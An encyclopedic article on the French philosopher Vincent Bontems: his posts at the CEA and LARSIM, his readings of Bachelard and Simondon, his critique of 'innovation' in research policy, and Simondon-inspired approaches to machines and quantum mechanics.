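# Vincent Bontems, philosopher of technology at the CEA: career, work on Bachelard and Simondon, and views on AI

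## Training, posts and collaborators

Vincent Bontems is a French philosopher of science and technology. He is a research director at the CEA (the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission, a public research body) and a professor at Paris-Saclay University. According to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Vincent Bontems*, his academic work deals mainly with the twentieth-century French philosophers Gaston Bachelard and Gilbert Simondon. More recently, he has written about generative AI.

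Bachelard (1884–1962) taught science in secondary schools before he taught philosophy, and Simons, Rutgeerts and colleagues trace his interest in the psychology and teaching of science to those years. Historians often call him the founder of historical epistemology, the French tradition that studies scientific knowledge through the history of its concepts and corrections. But in *L'épistémologie historique*, Braunstein, Moya Diez and Vagelli (2019) credit the term to Abel Rey's 1907 doctoral thesis.

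Simondon (1924–1989) was a professor at Poitiers and then at the Sorbonne, and founded a laboratory of general psychology and technology, according to his author page on Cairn.info. In 1958, according to the Collège de France, he defended a main thesis on individuation (the process by which an individual and its surroundings take shape together) and a secondary thesis on machines, which was published immediately as *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*.

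### First publications

Much less is recorded about how Bontems came to work on Bachelard and Simondon. Polytechnique Insights and his Cairn.info author page both begin with his work at the CEA, and the institution, year, subject and supervisor of his doctorate are undocumented.

In 2005 Bontems reviewed a collection on ethics and epistemology for the *Revue de synthèse*, a journal with its offices at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. The collection was prompted by *Impostures intellectuelles*, in which the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked the way some French thinkers borrowed from science. The review ran at the back of a special issue on physics and philosophy in Zurich, whose contributors read Bachelard alongside the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Alunni, Brian and Emery (2005), in *Sciences et philosophie au XXe siècle*, introduced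 the issue as an alternative to the vague relativism they saw in much late twentieth-century commentary on science. One book review is little evidence of Bontems's training, but it does place him, early on, among people who thought philosophers should learn from physics in detail.

Bontems then published two articles in 2006. One, in the *Revue d'histoire des sciences*, was on current issues in historical epistemology. The other, on encyclopaedism and the crisis of culture, appeared in the same issue of the *Revue philosophique* as a text by Simondon on the technical mentality. So Bontems had probably been reading Simondon before the creation of the laboratory where he worked for most of the following decade. He was interested in both physics and machines from early on, and his job there brought the two together.

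### A philosopher among physicists

The laboratory was LARSIM (Laboratoire de recherche sur les sciences de la matière), a small unit at Saclay for philosophical research on the sciences of matter. Étienne Klein, a physicist and philosopher known in France for his weekly science programme on the radio station France Culture, founded it in 2007 and still heads it, according to Normandie pour la Paix's profile *Etienne Klein*. Les Rencontres Économiques' profile *Etienne Klein* lists his subjects as the foundations of physics, the interpretation of quantum mechanics, time, and the relationship between science and society.

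The CEA and Université Paris-Saclay are the parent bodies of the Laboratoire de Recherche sur les Sciences de la Matière, according to the university's page on the laboratory, which lists papers by its members on a wide range of subjects. Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of physics, wrote on quantum correlations, low doses of radiation and moral questions in the metaverse. Maël Pégny wrote on computational complexity. Bontems published two papers on causality in history in 2014, including one on what historians could take from Einstein's relativity. In 2019 he published a paper interpreting quantum mechanics through Simondon's philosophy.

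Bontems and his collaborators wrote about nanoscience early on. At the start of 2008, Klein, Bontems and Grinbaum published *Nanosciences*, a fifteen-page article in the review *Le Débat* on what was at stake in the public argument over the field. That April, Bontems published a second article alone, in the review *Études*, on the imagery around nanotechnology. Its title presented a choice between two pictures of the very small, a "nanoworld" and a "nanocosmos".

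Klein later wrote a short book on the same subject, *Le Small Bang* (2011), in which he thanks Bontems, Grinbaum and Marc Pavlopoulos for teaching him about the stakes of nanoscience and says the book owes much to their joint work at LARSIM. The arguments are Klein's and can't be assumed to match those of the 2008 articles, but they give a fair idea of what the colleagues were discussing.

Klein begins with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a metal tip so fine that it can touch a single atom and move it. In 1989 Donald Eigler used one at IBM to spell the company's initials with thirty-five xenon atoms. "Nanotechnology", in the singular, first meant building like this, from the bottom up, atom by atom. It is the reverse of miniaturisation, in which an engineer starts with a block and carves most of it away. The word then spread to almost any technique with a precision of about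 a billionth of a metre, from electronics to ultrafine powders.

Klein thinks nanoscience deserves a layman's attention partly because it deals with sizes between a single atom, which need not have a definite position, and a table, which does. At these sizes, physicists can ask how the laws change as ten atoms become a thousand and then ten thousand. He also thinks talk about the field, which mixes salvation and apocalypse, shows what people now hope and fear from progress. He considers the researchers engineers as much as scientists, perhaps engineers first. Most of them trust quantum physics enough to build on it rather than test a theory, and they want to make objects with chosen electrical, mechanical or optical properties. As a result, basic and technological research tend to merge.

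If Klein is right about that, a philosopher of physics needs to know more than the history of theories to understand research whose result is something that works. Historical epistemology developed through the study of theories and of how one system of concepts corrects another.

### A week with the nuclear physicists

Bontems sets out his way of dealing with the problem most fully in a teaching programme. From 14 to 18 January 2013, LARSIM and the CEA's nuclear physicists held a workshop at Saclay on philosophical tools for physicists. Bontems and two nuclear physicists, Thomas Duguet and Stefano Panebianco, explain its purpose in the programme, *Enjeux et outils philosophiques pour le physicien*. They argue that physicists inherit their intellectual and material methods mostly without noticing, and that this inheritance both feeds and biases their research. They add that French scientific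 training teaches mathematics and physics but offers little help in thinking about the rest. The organisers, who included Duguet and Panebianco, invited both theorists and experimenters and assumed no knowledge of philosophy.

Bontems taught all six modules, about fifteen hours in total. The first covered four moments in the history of philosophy and physics: Plato's failed attempt to turn nature into geometry, Descartes's foundation for Galileo's physics, Kant's inquiry into what makes Newton's physics possible, and Comte's encyclopaedic ordering of the sciences. It traced how philosophers slowly gave up telling physicists what to do and began to correct their own metaphysics in light of physics. The second module presented Bachelard as the thinker who fully accepted this change, and applied his concepts to relativity and quantum mechanics. The part on quantum mechanics criticized the notion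 of an entity, meaning an object with sharp boundaries and a permanent identity. Bontems considers this notion an obstacle to understanding the theory, as he had argued in a 2011 paper with Christian de Ronde.

The third module turned to technology. Bachelard had coined the word "phenomenotechnique" to describe how modern physicists use elaborate equipment to produce the phenomena they study. To study the Higgs boson, for example, they have to produce it in an accelerator. Explaining physics therefore requires explaining its machines, and Bontems took the concepts for this from Simondon, who had worked out how to study the way a machine functions, its levels of organisation and the series of earlier machines from which it descends. The module's title calls this kind of study "mechanology". The main example was LARSIM's study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.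 That afternoon the astrophysicist Vincent Minier showed how he had applied the same concepts to the Herschel space telescope, tracing the lineage of its bolometers, detectors that measure radiation by the heat it produces in them.

It is a good argument, and it explains why a philosopher at a physics laboratory would see machines as part of his subject. It also suited the audience. The organisers point out that nuclear physicists design their own instruments and that this work is partly a craft, so they had practical experience of the lesson's topic, the evolution of machines.

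The remaining modules dealt with people rather than instruments. One covered the sociology of science, from Robert Merton's four norms of the scientific community, through the "strong programme" of David Bloor and Barry Barnes and Bruno Latour's relativist variant, to Pierre Bourdieu, who described science as a field in which researchers compete. The fifteen co-authors Cairn.info lists for Bontems include several sociologists, among them Gisèle Sapiro, Frédéric Lebaron and Julien Duval. Another module applied the ethics of consequences, duties and virtues to concrete cases from research, and the physicists were then asked whether they found these tools useful. Klein gave a seminar on the researcher's responsibility to society, starting from the idea of "responsible innovation", and Erwan Lamy gave one on relations between researchers and industry in nanotechnology.

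The last module returned to the theme of the *Études* article, that a scientific image changes its meaning when it leaves the laboratory because the public does not read it as specialists do. Bontems took his examples from nanotechnology and astrophysics. The week closed with a round table on failure, error and the effect of quantitative evaluation on careers. All this comes from a programme, which shows what Bontems and the organisers intended but not how the physicists responded.

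### Black ideas

Bontems's interest in words and images led to a book with the astrophysicist Roland Lehoucq. *Les Idées noires de la physique* (Bontems, Lehoucq and Pennor's, 2016) is about why physicists feel the need to blacken some of their ideas. The 208-page book, with twelve drawings by Scott Pennor's, covers five cases: the black sky, the black body, the black hole, dark matter and dark energy. The series is more striking in French, where *noir* means both "black" and "dark".

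The question is worth asking because the adjective means something different nearly every time. The night sky is black, which needs explaining because in an infinite, unchanging universe full of stars, every line of sight would end on a star. A black body is an ideal object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it, yet it glows when hot, and the Sun comes fairly close to being one. A black hole lets no light out. Dark matter does not absorb light at all, so "transparent" would describe it better. In "dark energy", the adjective hardly describes anything; it indicates that physicists do not know what is speeding up the expansion of the universe.

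Klein had made a similar complaint about the word "nanoparticle". Going by the usual sense of the prefix, it should mean something a billion times smaller than a particle, but a nanoparticle's diameter is about a billion times larger than that of what physicists call a particle. Both cases are close to Bachelard's concern with the images that scientists carry into their concepts without examining them. But Bontems and Lehoucq were writing for readers who don't need to know Bachelard to follow the question.

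### Simondon's readers, engineers and the present posts

While he worked with physicists, Bontems was also building an audience for Simondon. In 2008 he founded the Atelier Simondon, a workshop at the ENS. Bardin, Carrozzini and Rodriguez (2019) credit it with starting the international spread of Simondon studies, and credit Jean-Hugues Barthélémy with the next stage, in 2013. Bontems (2016) edited the proceedings of a ten-day conference held that same year at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy, as *Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur*.

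The biographical note to *Por que Simondon?* (Bontems, 2017), a Brazilian translation of an introductory essay, describes him as a researcher at LARSIM who ran a seminar at the engineering school Mines ParisTech, sat on Cerisy's board, and belonged to the French Physical Society's committee on physics and fundamental questions. In November 2016, LARSIM and the school's chair in innovative design jointly hosted his lecture *Régimes, créativité et invention* (MINES ParisTech, 2016), on what Simondon can teach about the different ways people create things. Bontems had first approached machines through accelerators and telescopes, and he was now speaking to people who teach invention. His book on research policy, *Au nom de l'innovation* (Bontems, 2023), is also part of his work on innovation.

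His current unit within the CEA is less clear. Polytechnique Insights and Cairn.info both list him as a research director there, and neither mentions LARSIM. The university's list of the laboratory's publications includes his 2019 paper, but nothing later links him to the laboratory. He may have moved, or the profiles may name only his employer and not his unit.

Bontems's other posts are well attested. Besides the professorship at Paris-Saclay, he co-directs a master's programme in technology and innovation management at the National Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology (INSTN). He also directs two book series at the publisher Les Belles Lettres, *L'Âne d'or* ("The Golden Ass") and *Multiversalisme*. The second shares its name with a movement that Bontems and several co-authors promote, which combines science and fiction to imagine other futures. Les Belles Lettres also published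 his 2025 book on Borges and AI. France's Defence Innovation Agency funds his current project, SPREADS, on the risks of algorithms and data in science.

Bontems came to AI through the theory of machines. Fabula, a French website for literary research, lists his chapter on technical individuation in an English-language collection on Simondon. The chapter's title includes the question "What is Called AI?" in brackets.

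## Bachelard, scientific progress and innovation

Bontems takes his idea of progress from Bachelard and later used it to judge how governments and companies manage research. Les Belles Lettres published his book *Bachelard* in 2010. *Bachelard, by Vincent Bontems* (Kotowicz, 2011) is a review of the book in *Kairos*, a philosophy of science journal published in Lisbon. Bontems has since developed his reading of Bachelard in articles and in a new edition of one of Bachelard's main works.

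### Knowledge that corrects itself

Bachelard thought that everyone starts learning science with habits and mental pictures that have always served them well. He called these epistemological obstacles when they get in the way of understanding. The first is immediate experience, or how things look and feel before anyone has measured them. According to *Bachelard ou le corps du savant comme obstacle épistémologique*, he distrusted even eyesight and wanted scientists to think with their instruments instead.

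Bontems (2015), in *La notion de mouvement chez Gaston Bachelard*, uses the example of motion. Common sense divides things into those that move and those that stay still. Aristotle's physics stayed close to this view, since he thought a body moves to reach its natural place. Galileo broke with it by treating motion as relative. If someone drops two objects together, both move relative to that person, but neither moves relative to the other, so it makes no sense to ask whether an object is "really" moving without specifying relative to what.

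Newton then brought back part of what Galileo had removed. He had noticed that the surface of the water in a spinning bucket stays flat while only the bucket turns, and becomes hollow once the water turns with it. The hollow can't come from the water's motion relative to the bucket, so Newton attributed it to rotation relative to absolute space. Einstein's general relativity removed that fixed background. Masses curve space and time, and a falling apple is as much a satellite of the Earth as the Moon is. The apple hits the ground, but if all the Earth's mass sat at a single point, it would trace an ellipse around that point and return to where it started.

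Physicists first understood motion as a state that a body had in itself, then as a relation between bodies, and finally as a consequence of geometry. Bontems calls this change "desubstantialisation". It wasn't steady, because Newton restored an idea that an earlier physicist had good reason to drop, and physicists did better work with it for two centuries.

### Newton seen from Einstein

In 2020 Bontems published the first critical edition of *Le nouvel esprit scientifique* (Bachelard, 1934). His introduction explains the general pattern behind such corrections, which Bachelard found in geometry. Euclid had assumed that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. Geometers wondered for some two thousand years how to prove this. Nikolai Lobachevsky denied it, hoping to reach a contradiction, but found none. He had found a second geometry, as consistent as the first,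 which describes figures on a curved surface. Mathematicians later came to see Euclid's plane as the case in which the curvature is zero.

First someone denies an old certainty, then the old and new systems coexist for a time, and finally the old one turns out to be a special case of the new. Bachelard called this last step "recurrence", because scientists reread a past theory in the light of the one that replaced it. He thought relativity had followed the same course, with Einstein denying the old certainty that two events are simultaneous either for everyone or for no one. Barthélémy (2025) describes the change as progress by subtraction, in which an apparent fact became a hypothesis that physicists no longer needed.

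A train makes a good test. Suppose it moves at speed v along a track, and something happens beside the track at position x and time t. In Newton's mechanics the passengers assign the event these values:

x′ = x − vt and t′ = t

Everyone shares one time. Einstein's theory uses the Lorentz transformations instead:

x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The passengers' time now depends on where the event happens. If two lamps 1,000 kilometres apart along the track light up at the same moment for someone on the ground, they light up about 0.9 billionths of a second apart for passengers travelling at 300 kilometres per hour. At that speed γ is larger than 1 by about four parts in a hundred trillion, so Newton's formulas are excellent for railways, but they fail completely for a proton in the Large Hadron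 Collider, where γ is about 7,000. If 1/c² were zero, the second pair of formulas would turn exactly into the first, much as a curved geometry turns into Euclid's when the curvature vanishes. The Swiss mathematician Ferdinand Gonseth had drawn this comparison in 1926.

In his introduction to Bachelard, Bontems disagrees with Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science, who argued in 1962 that theories on either side of a scientific revolution are "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common measure. Bontems answers that the common measure appears afterwards, because the new theory includes the old one. He thinks Bachelard had solved this problem before Kuhn raised it.

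This argument is too quick, because Kuhn knew that physicists can derive Newton's formulas from Einstein's for low speeds. He objected that the words had changed meaning, since Newton's mass is always conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. Calculations about trains can't settle that objection. But Bachelard never needed the meanings to stay the same, and even thought that a concept means most at the moment its meaning changes. He needed a comparison that works in one direction, and relativity provides it. A physicist who knows relativity can work out how far Newton's mechanics will be wrong on a train or in an accelerator, while a physicist who knows only Newton's mechanics can't. It seems reasonable to call that progress, whether or not physics is approaching a final truth. Kuhn himself believed in progress of a sort, since he thought that later theories solve more problems.

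### What the edition adds

Bachelard was fifty and teaching in Dijon when the book first appeared. Its six chapters cover geometry, relativity, matter and radiation, waves and particles, determinism, and finally a "non-Cartesian" theory of knowledge. Descartes had hoped to build science out of simple ideas on an absolutely certain foundation. Bachelard thought the physics of his time had ended the search for such a foundation and discredited the picture of a world made of very small things. Bontems (2019) argues that Bachelard's criticism of this picture prepared the way for Simondon, who treats relations as real and doesn't start from ready-made individuals.

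In his notes to the 2020 edition, Bontems identifies Bachelard's sources and allusions, describes the current state of knowledge, and admits that some of the analyses need revising. In the more combative introduction, he recounts that Bachelard attended a 1934 congress in Prague with several members of the Vienna Circle, the philosophers who wanted to rebuild science on logic and observation. Bachelard praised some of their books, but they made no effort to work with him. Bontems places him instead among the "neorationalists", a group including Gonseth and Hermann Weyl that studied how the mathematical structure of theories changes over time.

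According to Bontems, the war broke the group's momentum, and the later dominance of American analytic philosophy obscured its history. He complains that *Dialectica*, the review Gonseth and Bachelard founded with Paul Bernays after the war, is now an analytic philosophy journal that conceals its origins. He is clearly taking sides, but he recovers a part of the story that anyone who starts with the Vienna Circle will miss.

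Bontems's remarks on Bachelard's politics are less convincing. Bachelard joined the town council of Bar-sur-Aube in 1929 and stopped attending within a year, disappointed that his colleagues would not merge the local schools. In the 1930s he compared the *nouvel esprit scientifique*, or "n.e.s.", with the "n.e.p.", the policy under which Lenin let peasants sell their surplus and which Stalin ended in 1928. Bontems takes the comparison as a sign of opposition to Stalinism, but a play on initials is weak evidence for that. He also mentions an article that Bachelard wrote in support of the Popular Front, but that alliance included the French Communist Party, which was then loyal to Stalin.

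### Science by day, poetry by night

Bachelard warned scientists against images, but he also wrote a series of books in praise of them. In *Les rêveries terrestres de Gaston Bachelard* (2025), Bontems describes the series as an improvisation. While writing about fire in 1937, Bachelard found that he no longer wanted to treat its images only as obstacles to understanding combustion. Under the Occupation he had no access to scientific news, and wrote about water and air. He then wrote two volumes on earth, totalling more than 730 pages, one on the will that works against hard or soft matter and one on rest and shelter.

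Bachelard spoke of a daytime and a night-time side to his work, and commentators have long argued over how the two fit together. Jean-Claude Margolin suspected that creative imagination secretly governed both. Jean Starobinski thought Bachelard was defending the right to speak two separate languages. Jean-Claude Pariente dismissed the question as a false problem and thought the talk of day and night was little more than a way of brushing it aside.

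In his article on motion, Bontems distinguishes metaphor from analogy. A metaphor carries a word from one domain to another, while an analogy carries over a relation: a is to b as c is to d, even if a looks nothing like c. Bachelard uses both. He rejected Henri Bergson's idea of time as a continuous flow, yet he borrowed Bergson's language of flow to describe movement in dreams. Bontems sees no contradiction, because a metaphor is meant to convey inner life rather than describe the physical world. In his view, Bergson mistook a good description of dreaming for an account of physical motion.

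Bachelard used analogies to study how images are organised. He compares dreams of flight to a derivative, the rate at which one quantity changes with another. The dreamer's height means nothing, but rising feels like freedom and sinking like guilt. He also proposed a "law of isomorphism", by which a change in the image goes with a change in the dreamer. In the article on earth, Bontems's best example comes from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator kneads a soft mass and feels his bad temper dissolve.

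Bontems also reads "day and night" both as a metaphor, which opposes two things absolutely, and as an analogy, which refers to two alternating phases of one rotation. This fits Bachelard's remark about himself that he had worked in peace only after dividing his life into two almost independent parts, one for concepts and the other for images.

Bachelard's use of mathematics is harder to defend. In a book on the poet Lautréamont, he claimed that claws, pincers and suckers form a "group" of metaphors in a strictly mathematical way. In a mathematical group every element has an inverse, as −2 is the inverse of 2 under addition, and it's unclear what the inverse of a claw would be. Bontems concedes that a formal analogy can hold only between two mathematical sciences and that Bachelard's borrowings are allusive. They still come close to the kind of borrowing that Sokal and Bricmont attacked in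 other French thinkers.

### From progress to innovation

Physicists can check whether a new theory reproduces the results of the old one, but research policy has no such obvious test. In 2000 the European Union's leaders promised to make Europe the most competitive knowledge economy in the world within ten years. They failed, and in 2010 the European Commission launched a plan called "Innovation Union".

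*L'invention technique et théorique* makes a case for Bachelard as a guide to technological and political innovation, and criticizes philosophers' preference for starting from Simondon or Latour. In *Au nom de l'innovation* (2023), Bontems takes his account of scientific progress from Bachelard and his measure of technical progress from Simondon. That measure is concretization, in which a machine's parts come to work together and serve several functions at once. For Bontems, "innovation", by contrast, names a promise to speed up technical change, control its ends and make it more profitable. This promise has eclipsed the older idea of progress, and he objects that the single word now covers the pursuit of progress, profit and power.

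Bontems had been working on innovation for nearly a decade. In *What does Innovation stand for ?*, Bontems (2014) pointed out that innovation is on the agenda of every science policy, though hardly any policy defines it. The following year he gave a public lecture at MINES ParisTech, *De quoi l'innovation fut-elle le nom ?* (Bontems, 2015), whose title already refers to innovation in the past tense.

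The 2023 book traces innovation to political, sociological, economic and managerial origins, and the thinkers he discussed in 2014 give an idea of what these are:

- **Political.** Machiavelli warned that anyone who introduces a new order makes enemies of all who did well under the old one. Francis Bacon advised innovators to imitate time, which changes a great deal but does so quietly.
- **Sociological.** Gabriel Tarde explained social change by inventions that spread through imitation. Everett Rogers later described how a novelty passes from a few early users to the majority.
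- **Economic.** For Joseph Schumpeter an invention counts as an innovation only once an entrepreneur puts it to economic use, often at the expense of existing firms.
- **Managerial.** In the "linear" model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and production. The "chain-linked" model starts from design and the market and adds feedback between the stages. Bontems finds weaknesses in both.

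Bacon advised innovators to go slowly, whereas a ministry that promises innovation usually wants things to go faster. Bontems concluded in 2014 that "innovation" had become a "watchword" that hides such contradictions and justifies changing everything so that nothing changes.

Debono, in *Que fait l'innovation à la didactique des langues?*, an essay on language teaching, takes up the term and extends the criticism. People used to argue about progress politically, and critics could compare its supporters' promises with what had happened. The political project behind innovation is unclear, perhaps no more than endless growth, so critics have less to argue with. This is a fair description of many official speeches, but the three promises Bontems identifies are reasonably definite, and he tries to check them using case studies. He asks whether managers can speed up the development of a line of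 machines at will, whether every design process can have a goal fixed in advance, and how institutions put a value on research results.

The development of Covid-19 vaccines supports Bontems's view that innovation cannot be accelerated arbitrarily, but it also shows that policy can affect the pace. With money and urgency, companies brought vaccines into use within a year of the virus's genome being published, and governments sped up the trials and manufacturing. The messenger-RNA vaccines, however, drew on decades of earlier research, much of it done when few people expected a product. Governments could not have ordered that research to be done in a year.

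Bontems's argument also depends on the new word having changed how researchers behave, but those who write "innovation" on a grant application may go on doing what their predecessors called progress. He does ask what this style of management does to researchers' ethos and to the values of society. According to the *Actes du Colloque AFG SATW 2023* (2023), his alternative is the treaty behind CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which he proposed as a model of disinterested collaboration. Under that treaty, the member states do no military work there and make the results public. The model is attractive for particle physics but harder to apply to a battery or a drug, which someone has to manufacture and sell.

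The book ends with an essay on Ursula K. Le Guin's Earthsea stories, in which a wizard who knows a thing's true name has power over it. Bontems uses them to imagine a world where everything lives up to its name. In the real world, he proposes reserving the phrase *technologies d'avenir*, "technologies with a future", for innovations that open up longer-lasting futures. A long life can't be enough, since a bad machine can also last, so he needs an account of how machines improve to tell good ones from bad.

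## Simondon's theory of machines and what Bontems does with it

Simondon judged a machine first by its technical schema, the operating principle that makes it the kind of machine it is, and only then by what people do with it. In an internal combustion engine, fuel burns inside a cylinder and the expanding gas pushes a piston, whether the engine drives a car, a pump or a chainsaw.

### Why engines are not a family

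Most machines are named for their uses, so their names hide the schema. An engine (*moteur* in French, which also covers motors) is anything that sets something else in motion. *Gilbert Simondon's Genetic "Mecanology" and the understanding of laws of technical evolution* (Bontems, 2009) lists steam, gas, electric and spring engines and argues that they don't belong together. A spring engine stores energy in a strained piece of metal and then releases it, so it is more closely related to the crossbow. Knowing how to stop a boiler leaking doesn't help an engineer with a spring that has lost its tension.

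Simondon therefore sorted machines into technical lineages. A lineage is a series of machines that do the same thing in the same way, each descending from earlier ones. The first machine in a lineage is "abstract", meaning that each part does one job and otherwise doesn't interfere with the others. Simondon compared the parts of an early engine to people who work in turn without knowing each other. Concretization, the merging of these jobs, starts from the abstract machine. Bontems uses it to measure technical progress, and he thinks it makes no sense to speak of concretization outside a lineage.

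The simplest example is the set of metal fins on the cylinder of an air-cooled engine. They give the air more surface to carry heat away from and also stiffen the cylinder. For Simondon, a real invention removes the conflict between demands such as cooling and strength, so the engineer doesn't have to settle for a bit less of each. Bontems finds the same idea in TRIZ, a method for inventors that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed at about the same time.

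Simondon particularly admired a turbine for dams that the French engineer Jean Guimbal invented in 1953. Guimbal wanted to put the generator inside the water pipe, just behind the turbine. But in a generator small enough to fit there, the wires are so tightly packed that they would overheat and melt. He sealed the generator in a housing full of oil under pressure, which keeps the water out. The generator stirs the oil as it turns, and the oil carries the heat to the wall of the housing, where the water outside takes it away. A stronger flow of water makes the generator produce more heat, but it also cools the generator better.

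The water is what Simondon called the machine's associated milieu, the surroundings that the machine partly shapes and needs to function. Guimbal's generator would destroy itself in the open air. He could design it only by assuming a solution to the cooling problem that the finished machine itself would provide.

### From the tube to the transistor

Simondon traced the lineage of the electronic tube in detail. The simplest kind, the diode, has two electrodes in a glass bulb with the air pumped out. One electrode is hot and gives off electrons. Current flows when the other electrode is positive and attracts them. It stops when that electrode is negative, because the electrode then repels the electrons and is too cold to give off any of its own. A third electrode between the two, a grid, lets a small voltage control a much larger current, which makes the tube an amplifier. Between 1924 and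 1952, the base of the tube shrank until it vanished, while the working parts grew to fill the glass.

A semiconductor diode also conducts in only one direction, but it has no vacuum or hot electrode. The current crosses a boundary inside a solid crystal. Whether it belongs to the same lineage depends on how specifically one describes the schema. Simondon described the diode in 1958 as an asymmetric conductor, and the description fits a germanium crystal as well as a tube. Bontems defines a lineage more narrowly. For him tubes, transistors and microchips have "only a functional unity", and engineers moved from one lineage to another once the first had little room left for improvement.

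If that is right, Bontems can't strictly call the transistor a more concrete tube. But he also argues that when engineers replace one structure with another, there is progress only if the parts now work together better. The transistor does well by this standard. A tube needs a heater, which uses power all the time and eventually burns out, and a bulb to protect the vacuum. In a transistor, one piece of crystal supplies the charges, carries them and holds the device together. The result depends on the job, since very powerful radio transmitters continued to use tubes long after radios and computers had stopped using them.

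Bontems treats small size, which pleases buyers, as a possible result of concretization but not proof of it. In a 1968 interview, Simondon called heat engines superior to electric ones in some respects because they run without a network, and he recalled how useful steam engines had been to the French Resistance.

Bontems also asks whether inventions in a lineage follow a rhythm. Simondon had noticed long periods of small improvements that end in a crisis, when only a reorganisation of the whole machine will help. Bontems proposes to model the dates of these crises with an equation already in use for earthquakes:

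Tₙ − T_c = (T₀ − T_c) g⁻ⁿ

T₀ is the date of the first crisis, Tₙ the date of the nth crisis after it, and T_c the date on which the series converges. The constant g sets how fast the intervals shrink. If the first crisis comes in 1900, the series converges on 2000 and g is 2, the next three crises come in 1950, 1975 and mid-1987.

Other researchers have applied equations of this type to stock market crashes, particle accelerators and the history of jazz, and this range is a reason for suspicion. A short series is easy to fit when the equation has three adjustable numbers and a historian can decide which events count as crises. The equation could not have forecast the transistor. Bontems acknowledges that it gives only the timing of an invention, not its content, and that it works only within a lineage.

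### Ten days at Cerisy

Bontems and Barthélémy organised the Cerisy conference of August 2013 as the first large international meeting on Simondon. In his introduction to the proceedings, Bontems explains that they asked participants to apply Simondon's concepts to questions about the future and see whether they held up, because the organisers did not want to pose as heirs to a finished doctrine. The speakers came from thirteen countries and from fields as varied as astrophysics, design and psychotherapy. Bontems regrets the absence of biologists and chemists, which was a gap because Simondon's philosophy borrows so much from living things and crystals.

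The book has seven parts, on politics, design, technological culture, quantum physics, information and networks, collective life, and the directions Simondon's philosophy might take. Bontems's chapter on energy contrasts progress with power. Simondon and Bontems hold that a lineage of machines develops mainly as its internal problems are solved, with little influence from customers, whereas social constructivists explain machines by the groups that argue over them. The sharpest challenge to Simondon's theory came from Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher of technology, who set out the merits and limits of both approaches and argued for combining them.

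Bontems later surveyed the field in "On the Current Uses of Simondon's Philosophy of Technology", a chapter in *French Philosophy of Technology* (eds. Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent, 2018). He divides the work into three areas. In "techno-science", researchers study how instruments and laboratory objects function. Sacha Loeve, for example, asks when calling a molecule a machine is accurate and when it is only a metaphor. In "techno-aesthetics", a machine's beauty comes from its working. Simondon's example was a tractor, which is beautiful while it ploughs a field. "Techno-politics" covers attempts to give technology its place in culture and to stop people from judging it only by productivity.

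It is an insider's survey, in which Bontems describes his own work in the third person, but it includes evidence that fits Simondon's theory poorly. The historian Henning Schmidgen used the idea of a lineage to reconstruct a series of devices that physiologists built between 1861 and 1870 to time nervous impulses. He found that the instruments did not merge their functions as Simondon's engines and tubes had. Concretization may therefore describe some lineages well and others hardly at all.

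Bontems's main contribution to the first area is a table he drew from Simondon's late classification of machines. It pairs three things a machine can do with three scales and lists the quality that matters in each case.

| | Within the machine's own structure | Between the structure and its material | Between the machine and its wider environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive** (does not move) | Solidity | Resistance | Stability |
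| **Active** (transmits movement) | Mechanical yield | Energy yield | Transport yield |
| **Informational** (transmits information) | Fidelity | Sensitivity and precision | Complexity |

Bontems applies the table to the Herschel space telescope. Herschel's purpose is to collect infrared light, which is an informational task, but he places it in the first column. The telescope's passive side belongs in the last column, because its designers had to choose a material, silicon carbide, and a structure that would suit both the Earth and outer space. Keeping its shape was therefore the most demanding thing about this telescope, which a classification by use would have missed. Designers can't use the table to decide how much solidity to trade for sensitivity, though, and Bontems uses it to describe machines rather than to rank them.

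### Crystals and quantum mechanics

Simondon's theory of individuation covers everything that takes shape, including machines. *Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) explains that Simondon put the process first and treated individuals as its products. Philosophers have usually started with finished individuals, such as a planet, and then asked how they formed. Simondon thought his predecessors had gone wrong because they knew only stable equilibrium, in which nothing more can happen.

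Simondon's best-known counterexample is a crystal. Hot water dissolves a lot of salt, and if it cools undisturbed, it can hold more than it normally would at the lower temperature. Nothing changes until a tiny seed crystal falls in. Salt then settles on the seed, and each layer serves as a pattern for the next. The surrounding liquid grows weaker as the crystal grows, so the two take shape together. Before the seed arrived, the water held everything needed to make a crystal but contained no crystal, however small. Simondon called such a reserve of unresolved potential the pre-individual.

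Simondon had also tried applying the idea to quantum physics, but he withdrew that section when he published part of his thesis in 1964. When it later appeared, the physicist Françoise Balibar added a note warning readers that it was dated. Bontems had been interested in applying Simondon's work to physics since at least 2001, when he and Barthélémy published an article on relativity and the reality of relations. In the Cerisy volume, he and Christian de Ronde, a philosopher of physics, accept that there is no point in reviving the old section. They start from the mathematics of quantum mechanics and look for a realist reading, in which the theory describes something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, but they don't want to reduce that reality to a collection of tiny substances. They build the reading on three of Simondon's notions, pre-individuality, potentiality and phases.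 They returned to the project in a 2019 paper.

A pair of electrons shows why this is attractive. Physicists can prepare two electrons in a joint state that they write as

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

Each arrow stands for an electron's spin, which a measurement finds pointing either up or down. Each electron has an even chance of either result along any direction, and the formula gives it no definite spin direction of its own. Yet the relation between the two spins is definite, because two physicists who measure along the same direction always get opposite results. The minus sign, an example of what physicists call a phase, also matters. With a plus sign, the results would still be opposite along the vertical but would agree along some other directions. The two possibilities therefore express more than ignorance about which one is already the case, so it is tempting to treat them as a real pre-individual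 state.

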